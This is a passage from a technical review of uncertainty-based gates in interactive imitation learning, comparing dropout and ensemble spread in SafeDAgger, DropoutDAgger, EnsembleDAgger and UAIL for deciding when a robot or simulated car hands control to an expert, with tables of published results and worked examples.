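The usual alternative to dropout is a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The spread of their outputs is the uncertainty estimate. Dropout masks only vary one solution, whose parts were all trained together, whereas separate networks can reach different solutions that fit the data equally well and disagree elsewhere. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) reports that training each network on a resampled version of the data worked better in its experiments than standard Bayesian approximations.

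Djupskås and colleagues found something similar almost by accident. When they combined the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starts, the interval correctly widened in the gap and beyond the data. When they switched dropout off and used only the different starts, the interval's shape matched the Bayesian methods even more closely, so the useful part of the spread came from retraining.

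The main drawback of an ensemble is the extra training. Ten networks need ten training runs and ten sets of weights, and with DAgger all ten must be retrained after every round. Running the ensemble can take less compute than dropout, since ten networks need ten forward passes and dropout may need 50.

Chavare compared dropout with a ten-member ensemble on the bumper-beam simulations, using the same network architecture and 85 training simulations for both. The dropout network took 2.6 hours to train on a free graphics processor, and the ensemble took about ten hours on a faster one. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.89%, compared with 4.50% for dropout. But its two-standard-deviation bands contained the true displacement at only 42% of the time steps, compared with 100% for dropout. The results for the five held-out simulations follow.

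| Simulation | Dropout error | Dropout band width | Ensemble error | Ensemble band width | Ensemble coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.82% | 14.5 mm | 2.37% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 37 | 3.35% | 14.3 mm | 2.50% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 5 | 4.86% | 12.6 mm | 2.97% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 4.99% | 14.1 mm | 3.06% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 83 | 5.50% | 15.3 mm | 3.56% | 10.0 mm | 65% |

Nine of the ten ensemble members agreed closely and shared the same error, so disagreement between them could not reveal it. The same could happen with ten learners trained to imitate recordings that all lack the same recovery manoeuvre. To address a related problem, Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network to each member and train the member so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The members then agree where there are data, and their random networks make them differ elsewhere. The researchers tested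 this on exploration in reinforcement learning, not on requests for help.

Chavare concludes that only dropout gave trustworthy bands, which seems right for an engineer who wants an error bar. A gate that decides when to call a human needs bands that are wider when the error is larger. The ensemble's bands were three to four times as wide on the three simulations it predicted worst as on the other two, while the dropout bands hardly varied. Over the five simulations, the rank correlation between error and band width is 0.7 for the ensemble and 0.2 for dropout. Part of the 0.7 arises because one badly trained ensemble member inflated both the error and the width, and five cases are too few to settle the question. Still, the ensemble may have been better at picking out the harder cases, even though its error bars were worse.

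### An obstacle with two safe sides

Samples can also disagree when nothing is wrong. In the earlier obstacle example, a car can avoid the obstacle by steering −0.3 or 0.3, but suppose it hits the obstacle if it steers 0. Whether a dropout gate correctly decides when to call a human depends on how the expert chose a side and how the learner uses its samples.

If the expert avoids an obstacle by steering −0.3 or +0.3 at random, with equal probability, a network trained on squared error learns the average action, which is 0. With plenty of recordings, nearly every dropout mask gives a command close to 0, so the spread is low and the car drives into the obstacle without triggering human intervention. A second output trained to predict the noise variance would learn a value of 0.09, because every recorded action is 0.3 away from the average. But a gate that uses only epistemic uncertainty doesn't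 use that output.

If the expert always went around the obstacle on the nearer side, the right command jumps from −0.3 to 0.3 as the car's position crosses the middle of the road. Each dropout mask puts the jump in a slightly different place, so close to the middle, five of ten forward passes might give −0.3 and five 0.3, for a standard deviation of 0.3. All ten commands are safe, but their mean is 0, which steers the car at the obstacle. The alarm is therefore warranted if the car executes the mean, but false if the car picks one of the ten commands and keeps to that side until it is past the obstacle. A car that draws a new mask at every step could swing from side to side and still end up in the middle.

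The standard deviation of the dropout samples cannot distinguish a choice between two options from confusion. The samples themselves help somewhat, since two tight groups suggest two options and a wide scatter suggests confusion. But one of the groups may still be a wrong turn, so something has to check that each option is safe.

Discrete actions have the same difficulty. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid with holes by moving up, down, left or right. Each dropout pass gives a probability for every move. Their score adds the disagreement between passes (epistemic) to the average indecision within each pass (aleatoric), and the sum equals the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The score is log 2, or 0.69, if every pass gives left and right a 50% chance each, and also if half the passes give left a 100% chance and the other half give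 right a 100% chance. The gate therefore cannot distinguish a tie between two moves in a familiar state from disagreement between passes.

Monteiro and colleagues consider several valid paths a good reason to ask for help, because their helper, a language model, can break the tie. Asking a person to choose between two equally safe paths would mostly waste their time.

### Whether the right order is enough

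A gate can tolerate some of these errors. Monteiro and colleagues argue briefly that precise calibration is "less critical" because they use uncertainty to trigger help and not as a calibrated signal. This holds when the distortion keeps the states in the same order of uncertainty and the threshold is adjusted to match. For example, if dropout gives a standard deviation ten times too small in every state, a threshold ten times lower produces exactly the same handovers.

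Their experiments do not test whether dropout gets the order right. They ran 100 passes per step at a dropout rate of 0.2, with helpers of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. An agent trained on 8×8 grids never reached the goal alone on 4×4 grids, but it earned a reward of 0.95 out of 1 with a 32-billion-parameter helper. In these transfer tests, however, the score exceeded the threshold at every step, so calling the helper at every step without using dropout would have done as well. On new grids of the size the agent had trained on, the gate called the helper at between 0% and 59% of steps, but help brought no real improvement. Where performance held up, the helper rarely changed the agent's move, so it made little difference which steps the gate selected. The helper was also a language model in a simulated grid, so these results do not bear on human supervision.

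Active learning is a better test of the order because it uses the score only to choose which example to label next. The algorithm scores many unlabelled examples, gets the label for the one with the highest score, retrains the model and repeats. Foong and colleagues tested this on measurements from a naval propulsion system, with 14 inputs. Each method started with five random examples and chose 50 more. The table gives the final error on test data (always predicting the average would give an error of about 1).

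| Hidden layers | Dropout, highest spread | Dropout, random choice | Gaussian process, highest spread | Gaussian process, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by dropout spread was much worse than choosing at random, and in deeper networks it made little difference. The Gaussian process cut its error to a third or less. Foong and colleagues traced the one-layer dropout network's failure to clusters it kept sampling because its spread there did not fall, an example of Osband's objection on real data. They chose this dataset because they already knew active learning failed on it, so the result shows that ranking by spread can be badly wrong, but not how often.

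Similar scores do work elsewhere. In Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System*, learners that chose their own experiments in a simulated building generally predicted its temperatures better than learners given random experiments. Error was 54% lower in the best case, but the gain varied considerably across the 14 scoring methods and the test conditions.

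Dropout spread is also harder to use for gating than for active learning. An active learner uses one network to compare candidates that are all available at once, while a gate compares the spread at each new state with a threshold fixed earlier. Retraining can shift the whole scale of the spread, so a threshold that used to catch the risky states may then catch every state or none, even if the new network ranks the states perfectly by risk.

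So the reply holds for a learner that no longer changes, if trials on the task itself have shown that its spread is higher in the states where it needs help than in the others. It fails where the spread is flat, because no threshold can separate states with the same spread. It also fails in a gap where the spread is lower than at the data on either side, because any threshold low enough to catch the unfamiliar states in the gap also triggers requests for help in the familiar ones.

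## Rules that compare the learner with the expert

A learner that is confidently wrong has a low dropout spread, so a gate that checks only the spread leaves it in control. If the expert also supplies an action at every step, the gate can catch such mistakes by measuring the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. Menda and colleagues built their dropout gate, DropoutDAgger, this way, extending an earlier rule that uses the distance alone.

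### SafeDAgger's distance test

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced the earlier rule as part of a method called SafeDAgger. The learner acts if

‖learner's action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ,

and otherwise the expert acts. Their learner drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS from camera images, with steering commands between −1 and 1. They ignored the brake and set τ to 0.0025, which lets the steering differ by up to 0.05. After behavioural cloning, the learner passed this test on 77.7% of the training examples.

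The expert was a rule-based program that had the exact positions of the car and the surrounding traffic. But Zhang and Cho also had human drivers in mind, who would soon tire of labelling every frame, so they trained a second network, the *safety policy*, to predict from the camera image whether the learner would fail the test. The expert drives and supplies labels only when the safety policy predicts a failure, so the exact test is needed only to train the safety policy.

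Right after behavioural cloning, the learner and the safety policy together drove the test tracks perfectly, with the expert in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly by itself. It also improved faster than a learner trained with plain DAgger on the same number of examples. The tests covered at most three laps on each of three tracks, so they could easily have missed a rare failure.

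Menda and colleagues object to the distance test itself, because a threshold strict enough to catch dangerous steering errors near a wall is too strict on an open road, where larger errors do no harm. Their rule therefore also checks whether the learner's dropout samples agree. They compared it with the exact distance test rather than the safety policy because they were not trying to reduce the number of expert queries.

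### DropoutDAgger step by step

At every time step, DropoutDAgger does the following:

1. It runs the learner N times on the current observation, each time with a new dropout mask, to get actions a₁, …, a_N.
2. It gets the expert's action, a*.
3. It computes the share of the learner's actions that lie within a radius τ of the expert's: p̂ = (1/N) × (number of aᵢ with ‖aᵢ − a*‖ ≤ τ).
4. If p̂ is at least p, a threshold between 0 and 1, the learner's mean action goes to the robot. Otherwise the expert's action does.

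Labelling and retraining work as in plain DAgger. (τ is a plain distance here, not a squared one.)

In the earlier example, eight of the ten steering commands were between 0.07 and 0.13, and the other two were 0.30 and 0.40. If the expert would steer 0.10 and τ is 0.06, only those eight lie between 0.04 and 0.16, so the share is 0.8. If p is 0.9, the expert acts because the share is below p. The distance test with the same τ would let the learner act, because the mean command of 0.15 is only 0.05 from the expert's.

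The comparison also catches the confident mistake from the obstacle example, where nearly every mask gives a command close to 0. The expert steers −0.3 or 0.3, so the share is zero and the expert takes over. But if the learner confidently steers right where the expert happens to prefer left, the share is also zero, and the rule raises a false alarm.

The share varies from sample to sample. If the ten commands are the true distribution and the software draws ten new ones, at least nine of them fall within the radius 38% of the time. The learner then keeps control, although the rule would give control to the expert if it used unlimited passes. With a hundred passes, this happens about 0.6% of the time.

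A less obvious weakness is that the rule checks the individual samples but executes their mean. Suppose the two outlying commands were both 1.00 (full right). The share would still be 0.8, but the mean would be 0.28, three times as far from the expert's command as τ allows. With p = 0.6, the value in Menda and colleagues' main experiment, DropoutDAgger would execute this mean, while the distance test would not allow it. So adding dropout does not always make the rule safer.

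Extreme settings reduce the rule to simpler methods. If the dropout rate d is 0, all the samples are identical and only the distance test remains. If τ is 0, the expert practically always acts, as in behavioural cloning. If p is 0, the learner always acts and the expert only labels.

### Experiments with DropoutDAgger

Menda and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that has six motor commands and earns a reward for the distance it covers. The expert was another neural network, which they had trained by reinforcement learning. They used d = 0.05, τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6, and averaged the results over 50 episodes. In a second version, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the learner's observations but not to the expert's.

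They measured "learning" by the reward the learner earned alone, and "safety" by the reward of the combined system, in which the gate switched between learner and expert. They called a method safe if the combined system did as well as the expert alone.

DropoutDAgger met this standard both with and without noise. Plain DAgger and the distance test did not, and noise made their combined systems worse. The learner improved about as fast with DropoutDAgger as with the other DAgger variants, and noise slowed learning with every method.

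The second task had a car that moves at a fixed speed and controls only how fast it turns. It had to leave a room 100 metres square through an exit 20 metres wide. The expert, again a program, had the car's exact position, but the learner had only 100 distance measurements from a simulated lidar (a laser scanner). If x is a true distance, the learner received

z₁ + (1 + z₂)x,

cut off at 0 and 100 metres, where z₁ and z₂ are random. Menda and colleagues list a standard deviation of 10 metres for both. For z₂, which multiplies a distance and so has no unit, this may be a misprint. Taken literally, it would turn about 92% of the readings of a wall 50 metres away into 0 or 100.

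DropoutDAgger was also safe on the car, and it trained the best learner. The distance test and behavioural cloning were equally safe but trained worse learners. Compared with the distance test, DropoutDAgger was therefore safer on the running robot and trained a better learner on the car.

When Menda and colleagues varied the settings, a smaller τ or a larger p put the expert in control more often, and learning fell towards the level of behavioural cloning. Raising d from 0.05 to 0.1 appeared to make learning less sensitive to τ and p. Every setting they tried was perfectly safe by their measure, so the experiment does not show how loose the rule can be before accidents begin.

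Reward is also a crude measure of safety. If one of 50 episodes ended in a crash and earned nothing, the average reward would fall by only 2%. A gate that hardly ever let the learner act would get a perfect safety score, and the reward doesn't measure how often the expert was in control.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from dropout. On the running robot, the distance test had a threshold of 0.6, twice DropoutDAgger's radius. If the dropout spread were small and the same in every state, DropoutDAgger's decisions would depend only on how far the learner's mean action was from the expert's. It would then be equivalent to a distance test with a threshold of about 0.3, and the stricter threshold alone could make the combined system safer. Menda and colleagues chose both thresholds by grid search, so they did not simply put the distance test at a disadvantage. But comparing the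 methods at equal shares of expert control would have been more informative.

### Separating doubt from discrepancy

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) replaced the share with two conditions. *Discrepancy* is the squared distance between the learner's mean action and the expert's action. *Doubt* is the variance of the learner's action. The learner acts only if discrepancy is at most τ and doubt is at most χ.

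EnsembleDAgger also replaced dropout with an ensemble, after a test on a simple curve in which the ensemble's spread looked more like a Gaussian process's. The two conditions would work with dropout as well. For the ten steering commands, discrepancy is 0.05², or 0.0025, and doubt is 0.0108. If τ is 0.0036 (the square of 0.06) and χ is 0.005, discrepancy is below its limit τ but doubt is above its limit χ, so the expert acts. With the two outliers at 1.00, discrepancy rises to 0.0324, so the expert acts whatever χ is. Unlike DropoutDAgger, this rule never allows a mean action that is too far from the expert's.

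The rule relies on the earlier argument that experts avoid risky states, so unfamiliar states probably leave less room for error. Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink gradually as doubt rises. Menda and colleagues tried a limit inversely proportional to doubt, but settled for two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret.

They first compared the conditions on a simulated pendulum that the controller has to balance upright. The expert was a formula whose torque was limited, so even it could not recover from some states. They adjusted the thresholds so that the doubt rule alone and the discrepancy rule alone let the learner act in equally large parts of the state space. The parts allowed by the doubt rule lay close to the training data, while those allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered, and some were in dangerous regions where the learner's action happened to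 match the expert's.

They then fixed the thresholds in advance and ran six rounds of training 30 times. A run counted as a failure if it reached a state from which the expert could not recover. The doubt rule had no failures in these 180 runs and also produced the best learner. If the runs were independent and equally risky, zero failures in 180 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%. The discrepancy rule had failures at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold led to fewer failures but worse learning. With these thresholds, the doubt rule let the learner act in a much smaller part of the state space, which probably explains some of its safety but does not explain why the learner improved faster.

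Two unrelated controllers can easily agree by chance on the pendulum because the action is a single number. If they agreed on one motor command a fifth of the time, they would agree on six independent commands only once in 15,625 steps. HalfCheetah, which has six commands, is therefore a fairer test of the discrepancy rule. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and repeated each experiment 100 times. For the same loss of reward in the combined system, the doubt rule still produced a better learner.

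The combined system was safer with both conditions than with either alone, as expected, because the rule gives the expert control whenever either condition fails. Learning was slightly better than under the doubt rule at one of the five pairs of thresholds. Menda and colleagues say they have no strict definition of safety for this robot, so the evidence is again about reward.

In these two tasks, the condition that does not use the expert's action was more useful than the one that does. This favours gates that use doubt alone, provided that doubt rises with distance from the data. The ensemble's doubt rose this way on the pendulum, but the dropout spread in small networks often does not.

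### Does the choice of rule affect learning?

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) compares a new method with all three as baselines on five simulated tasks. Each learner received 20 extra demonstrations, one at a time, and retrained from scratch after each. The expert was a person in a small grid world, a trained network in Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place), and a script in the other tasks, which included opening a door. As a control on three of the task versions, the expert corrected one randomly chosen recorded failure in each round. The table gives the final success rates in per cent.

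| Task and input | SafeDAgger | DropoutDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | Random failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, images | 88.8 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Push-T, exact state | 82.0 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 82.3 |
| Door, images | 82.4 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 80.0 |

DropoutDAgger's standard errors here are between 0.7 and 2.7 points, so it had no clear advantage over random choice. Average success rates over all ten combinations of task and input were 86.5% for SafeDAgger, 88.3% for DropoutDAgger and 88.5% for EnsembleDAgger. About three quarters of DropoutDAgger's lead over SafeDAgger came from one combination, wiping a surface with image input, where it was 13.6 points ahead.

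Khanal and colleagues may have tested a different rule from the original DropoutDAgger, because they describe it as a gate based on the dropout spread and don't mention the distance to the expert. They also measured performance only after training, so their comparison doesn't count failures during training. The random control learns from failures that a good gate would prevent, and on a real robot preventing them could matter more than a few points in success rate.

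### When the expert is a person

Neither DropoutDAgger nor EnsembleDAgger reduces the attention required of a human expert, because both need the expert's action even while the learner is in control. Menda and colleagues suggest that EnsembleDAgger could save queries because the gate has to check discrepancy only when doubt is low, but when doubt is high, the expert has to act. The full rule therefore needs the expert at every step, and only the doubt rule used alone would reduce the expert's work.

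Published query counts can omit expert actions that the comparison requires. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports an average of between 1,300 and 2,000 expert queries for EnsembleDAgger on a simulated double pendulum with 15,000 training steps, compared with more than 15,000 for plain DAgger. If the gate used the discrepancy condition, the EnsembleDAgger figure omits some of the expert actions the gate needed, and a human expert would have had to supply those too.

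In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2025) tried EnsembleDAgger with a real person. A four-legged robot with a net attached to its body had to scoop up three balls. The person watched through the robot's camera and used a hand-held controller to supply commands 30 times a second, whether or not they took effect. Early in each episode, the learner kept control while making wrong movements. The person found they could regain control by deliberately giving excessive commands, which raised the discrepancy above its threshold. Control then switched too abruptly for the person to react in time, and the robot hit a wall.

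The exaggerated commands also do harm after the collision, because the method stores every expert action as a training label. The learner would later train on commands that the person gave only to trigger the gate.

Kobayashi stopped after one trial because of the burden on the person, so this evidence is anecdotal. The thresholds may also have been too loose. In simulations with programs as experts, the same thresholds led to large drops in reward during training, while a discrepancy threshold ten times lower kept the reward high but produced a less robust learner. The ten networks of the ensemble also shared all their layers except the last, which may have made their outputs too similar. But the conflict between person and gate does not depend on these details, because a person who notices that a command has no effect will try a stronger one, while a program gives the same action whether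 or not it is in control.

After deployment, the comparison would require a driver to steer constantly, which leaves little benefit from automation. SafeDAgger's safety policy avoids this, but it can still hand control back and forth too often for a human supervisor. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) modified SafeDAgger to reduce these switches by an average of 60% on three simulated tasks without making the learner worse.

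During an intervention, the comparison requires no extra work from the person, who is already supplying actions. A gate can therefore return control once the learner's proposed actions have stayed close to the person's for a while, even if dropout alone triggered the intervention.

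## Rules that use the learner's uncertainty alone

A person can do other work between interventions only if the gate doesn't need their actions. The simplest gate of this kind runs the learner N times on the current observation, computes the variance of the outputs, and requests help if the variance exceeds a threshold. The ten steering commands have a variance of 0.0108, which would trigger a handover at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.02.

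Lee and colleagues used this test in their simulated rally car. They added the dropout variance to the predicted noise variance, and a planning program took over the steering when the sum passed the threshold. *Active Imitation Learning for Thermal- and Kernel-Aware LFM Inference* (Shen, Shen et al., 2026) uses the dropout variance alone in a scheduler that moves computing tasks between processor cores to prevent overheating. When the variance is too high, the scheduler queries the statistical model that its network learned to imitate. In both systems the expert is a program, so an unnecessary request wastes only some computing time.

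### UAIL's score

Cui and colleagues designed Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning (UAIL) for a system in which the expert is a human driver, and they wanted a score that reflects several kinds of inconsistency. UAIL sorts the N samples into bins and computes four quantities from p, the share of samples in each bin. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns the ten steering commands into eight of 0.1, one of 0.3 and one of 0.4.

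| Quantity | Definition | Value for the ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, H | −Σ p log p | 0.64 |
| Variation ratio, VR | share of samples outside the fullest bin | 0.2 |
| Distance, D | average distance from the most common action | 0.05 |
| Change, C | Σ p log(p / p at the previous step) | depends on the previous step |

Entropy is zero if all the samples fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly over all the bins. The value of 0.64 is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Cui and colleagues' formula for D averages unsquared distances, which gives (0.2 + 0.3)/10 = 0.05, although they call D a standard deviation. Squared distances would average 0.013.

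The score for one step is

U = (C × H × VR + λD)²,

where λ is a weight that brings the two terms to a similar size. Cui and colleagues multiply the first three quantities because each was noisy when used alone. They square the result to reduce noise further. Squaring doesn't change which of two steps has the higher score, but it gives large values more weight when UAIL adds up scores from several steps.

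The most common action can also serve as the steering command. For the ten samples, this gives 0.1 instead of the mean of 0.15. In the earlier obstacle example, the car would steer to one side. The score is still high in that case, so UAIL can raise a false alarm.

Sorting into bins can also exaggerate small differences between samples. Suppose five samples are 0.14 and five are 0.16. They differ by 0.02, but rounding puts them into two bins, so H is 0.69, VR is 0.5 and D is 0.05. All three values are at least as high as for the ten commands with two real outliers. Cui and colleagues note that the right bin width depends on the problem and the number of samples.

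*WISER-RL* (2026) avoids bins by scoring the agreement between two samples as exp(−distance²/2h²), where h sets the distance at which agreement fades. The uncertainty is one minus the expected agreement between two independent samples. With h = 0.1, it is about 0.32 for the ten commands and 0.01 for the ten samples at 0.14 and 0.16. *WISER-RL* draws its samples from a policy with random outputs instead of from dropout, but the formula would work for either.

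### When the disagreement is steady

The change term C is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current distribution of samples and the previous one. If the samples disagree in the same way as they did one step earlier, C is zero, and so is the product C × H × VR, however large H and VR are. Only λD can then indicate a problem.

The opposite problem arises when a sample falls into a bin that was empty one step earlier. The formula then divides by zero, and C is infinite. Adding a small constant to the count in every bin can prevent this, but the published formula doesn't include one, and its size strongly affects C. Suppose there are 21 bins from −1 to 1, and all ten samples were in the 0.1 bin at the previous step. For the ten commands, adding 0.01 to each count gives a C of 0.74, while adding 1 gives 0.03.

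Empty bins also fill by chance. If an action has a true probability of 10%, then with 20 samples per step its bin is empty at one step and occupied at the next about 11% of the time, even if the road and the car's position on it stay the same.

UAIL adds up the values of U from the last T steps and gives the human control while the sum exceeds a threshold, η. Summing makes a single noisy step less likely to trigger a handover, but it interacts badly with the change term. In the next table, all ten samples agree before step 1. From step 1 on, the samples at every step are the ten commands from the example. The smoothing constant is 0.01, and for illustration λ is 2, T is 5 and η is 0.06.

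| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score U | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Sum of the last five | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.050 |
| In control | learner | learner | learner | human | human | learner |

The handover comes three steps after the disagreement begins. At step 6, the initial jump drops out of the window and the learner gets control back, although its samples disagree exactly as much as before. A lower threshold or a larger λ would prevent this here, but someone would have to check for it because it isn't obvious from the formula.

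Another way to ignore brief noise is to require a high score at several steps in a row. Khanal and colleagues mark the start of a failure at the first step from which the learner's loss stays above a threshold for K consecutive steps. One extreme value can't trigger this rule, though it can push a sum over the limit. A live gate with the same rule couldn't react until the K-th high step.

UAIL's gate can run without the human's action, but the algorithm stores what the human does on every frame, including the frames on which the learner drives. The driver therefore has to keep steering throughout, which carries the same risk of distorted labels that Kelly and colleagues described for plain DAgger. An engineer could easily change this by recording only the interventions, but would then collect fewer labels.

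### Predicting driving errors

Cui and colleagues first tested whether the score predicts mistakes. They used an existing network that sets steering and throttle from a front camera image and the car's speed. They ran the network, trained on two hours of human driving in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, in a second town in familiar and unfamiliar weather. They recorded three kinds of infraction: collisions, crossing into the opposite lane, and driving onto the curb. To compute the score, they took 20 dropout samples per step and added 0.6 times the throttle score to the steering score.

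A low threshold catches more infractions but also raises more false alarms. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate (the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm) against the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that set it off) at every possible threshold. A random alarm produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, and a perfect alarm produces an area of 1. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it measures how well the score ranks cases. It does not determine which threshold to use.

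In driving, a useful alarm comes before the infraction, so it isn't obvious which cases count as dangerous. Cui and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if an infraction followed within 3, 5 or 10 steps, or roughly 1, 1.7 or 3.3 seconds in their simulation. An alarm eight steps before a collision is therefore a false positive unless the 10-step window is used.

The combined score had a larger area under the curve than the spread of the steering or throttle samples alone. Cui and colleagues conclude that their score reliably predicts infractions, but they plot the curves without giving areas or rates, so it's hard to say how reliable it is. A longer window also makes chance hits more likely. If any alarm inside the window counts as predicting the infraction, an alarm that goes off at random on 10% of steps would predict 27% of infractions with a 3-step window and 65% with a 10-step window.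 The tests covered only routes on which the network had committed at least one infraction, so they don't measure how often the alarm would go off on routes that the network drives well.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, evaluate gates over whole runs instead of individual steps. They average the share of failed runs in which the gate requested help and the share of successful runs in which it did not. Failed runs tend to last until the time limit, so even a timer set to the usual length of a successful run would do well on this measure. They therefore also record how early each gate requests help. Their own gate ignores the learner's uncertainty and detects when progress on the task, estimated from video, stalls or reverses. Its average on this measure was at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks, higher than that of any gate they compared it with, none of which used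 dropout.

The driving network also receives a command at each moment: follow the road, turn left, turn right or go straight. Cui and colleagues found that the ROC curve had a different shape for each command, so each would need its own threshold to reach a similar true-positive rate. They also found that the median score, averaged over five sets of 9,600 frames, was 0.73 for following the road and 0.89 for turning right.

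Unfamiliarity had a smaller effect. The network's training data came from Town 1. The next table gives the medians, averaged over the four commands, for the sets that included other traffic.

| | Familiar weather | Unfamiliar weather |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Town 2 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

A new town or new weather raised the score a little, but changing both raised it no more than changing one. A single threshold would probably lead to many more requests in right turns than on open road, whether or not the place was familiar. The extra requests may still be useful, because turns are harder to drive, but a measure of missing data shouldn't behave this way.

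### Twelve drivers in a simulator

Next, Cui and colleagues tested whether the gate helps to collect better training data. Twelve people drove a simulated car in Town 1 with a steering wheel, for a total of two hours under each of three conditions:

- **Random switching:** the learner had control 40% of the time, at random moments. This is a single round of DAgger.
- **Injected noise:** the human drove, and every five frames the software disturbed the car's heading by up to 30 degrees, so that the driver had to correct it.
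- **UAIL:** the human had control when the summed score was above the threshold.

Cui and colleagues added the data from each condition to the same starter set of older recordings and trained a network on each combination. For comparison, they trained networks on the starter set alone, on the starter set plus randomly selected older recordings, on the starter set plus the older recordings with the highest uncertainty scores (their *active filter*), and on the complete older dataset. All the enlarged starter sets were the same size. Cui and colleagues tested the networks on intersections with equal numbers of left turns, right turns and straight crossings.

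| Training data | Infraction rate during collection | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Km per infraction, Town 1 | Km per infraction, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter set | – | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Starter + random selection | – | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Starter + active filter | – | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| All older recordings | – | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
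| Starter + random switching | 20.05% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Starter + injected noise | 19.54% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Starter + UAIL | 13.83% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

UAIL had the lowest infraction rate during collection, about 30% below the other two methods, and it produced the network with the highest success rates. It led random switching by a wide margin in both towns, and led injected noise by one percentage point in Town 1 and ten in Town 2. Cui and colleagues do not report the number of test cases or the variation between training runs, so chance could account for some of the lead over injected noise.

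The results for distance between infractions are less clear. In both towns, UAIL did better than random switching and injected noise, but the active filter did slightly better than UAIL without any new driving. The network trained on the starter set had the lowest success rate, yet in Town 2 it drove further between infractions than the networks trained with random switching or injected noise. Cui and colleagues explain that a network that hasn't learned to turn can drive a long distance without an infraction and still fail to reach its destination.

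The infraction rate during collection could be lower under UAIL simply because the human drove more. The learner had control 40% of the time under random switching, but Cui and colleagues don't give the corresponding share for UAIL. More human driving would be expected to reduce infractions even if the gate's switches were poorly timed. The comparison with injected noise also favors UAIL on safety, since the noise itself can push a car onto the curb.

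The active filter is a cleaner test of the score, because it involves no handovers and the comparison network trained on the same amount of data from the same recordings. Choosing recordings by uncertainty instead of at random raised success from 0.52 to 0.68 in Town 1 and from 0.34 to 0.51 in Town 2. It also did better than using all the recordings, which Cui and colleagues attribute to conflicting driving styles in the full dataset. But scores were higher in turns and the test consisted of intersections, so the filter may have helped simply by selecting recordings with many turns. A comparison with recordings selected for their turns, without using dropout to choose them, would settle this.

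Cui and colleagues also wanted the three conditions to require equal effort from the drivers. They asked the drivers to rank the conditions by how easy the car was to drive, without telling them which was which. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.48, 0.74 and 0.77), and the researchers took this as evidence that the effort was about equal.

The inference is weak. If all twelve drivers answered and each compared the conditions, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed a moderate one. Opinions of UAIL also had two peaks, with some drivers finding it easier than others did, and comparing averages can hide such a split. Ease of driving also isn't quite the same as effort, because a condition could feel easy and still require constant attention.

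### Returning control

A gate also needs a rule for ending an intervention. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from starting one. UAIL uses the same threshold for both, so it returns control to the learner as soon as the summed score falls below η. The learner then resumes at the edge of the region where it needed help, and a slight drift is enough to trigger another request.

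Random dropout masks alone can cause the same flicker. Suppose the ten steering commands are the true distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.104, and a plain gate requests help when the standard deviation is above 0.10. With 100 passes per step, the measured standard deviation is below 0.10 more than a third of the time, so control switches between the learner and the human at roughly every second step.

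The usual solution is *hysteresis*, which means using a lower threshold for the hand-back than for the handover, as a thermostat does to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. If the gate hands control to the human above 0.10 and returns it only below 0.05, the value measured with 100 passes will almost never fall far enough by chance, so the human keeps control until the learner's outputs have actually come closer together.

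The gap between the two thresholds has to be wider than the noise in the score, though. With ten passes, there is an 11% chance of drawing neither outlying command, so the gate would wrongly return control after nine steps on average. Lowering the second threshold would hardly help, because even the eight similar commands have a standard deviation of 0.019. Requiring three low scores in a row would reduce the chance of a mistake on any three steps to about 0.1%, but would keep the person in control for at least two extra steps each time.

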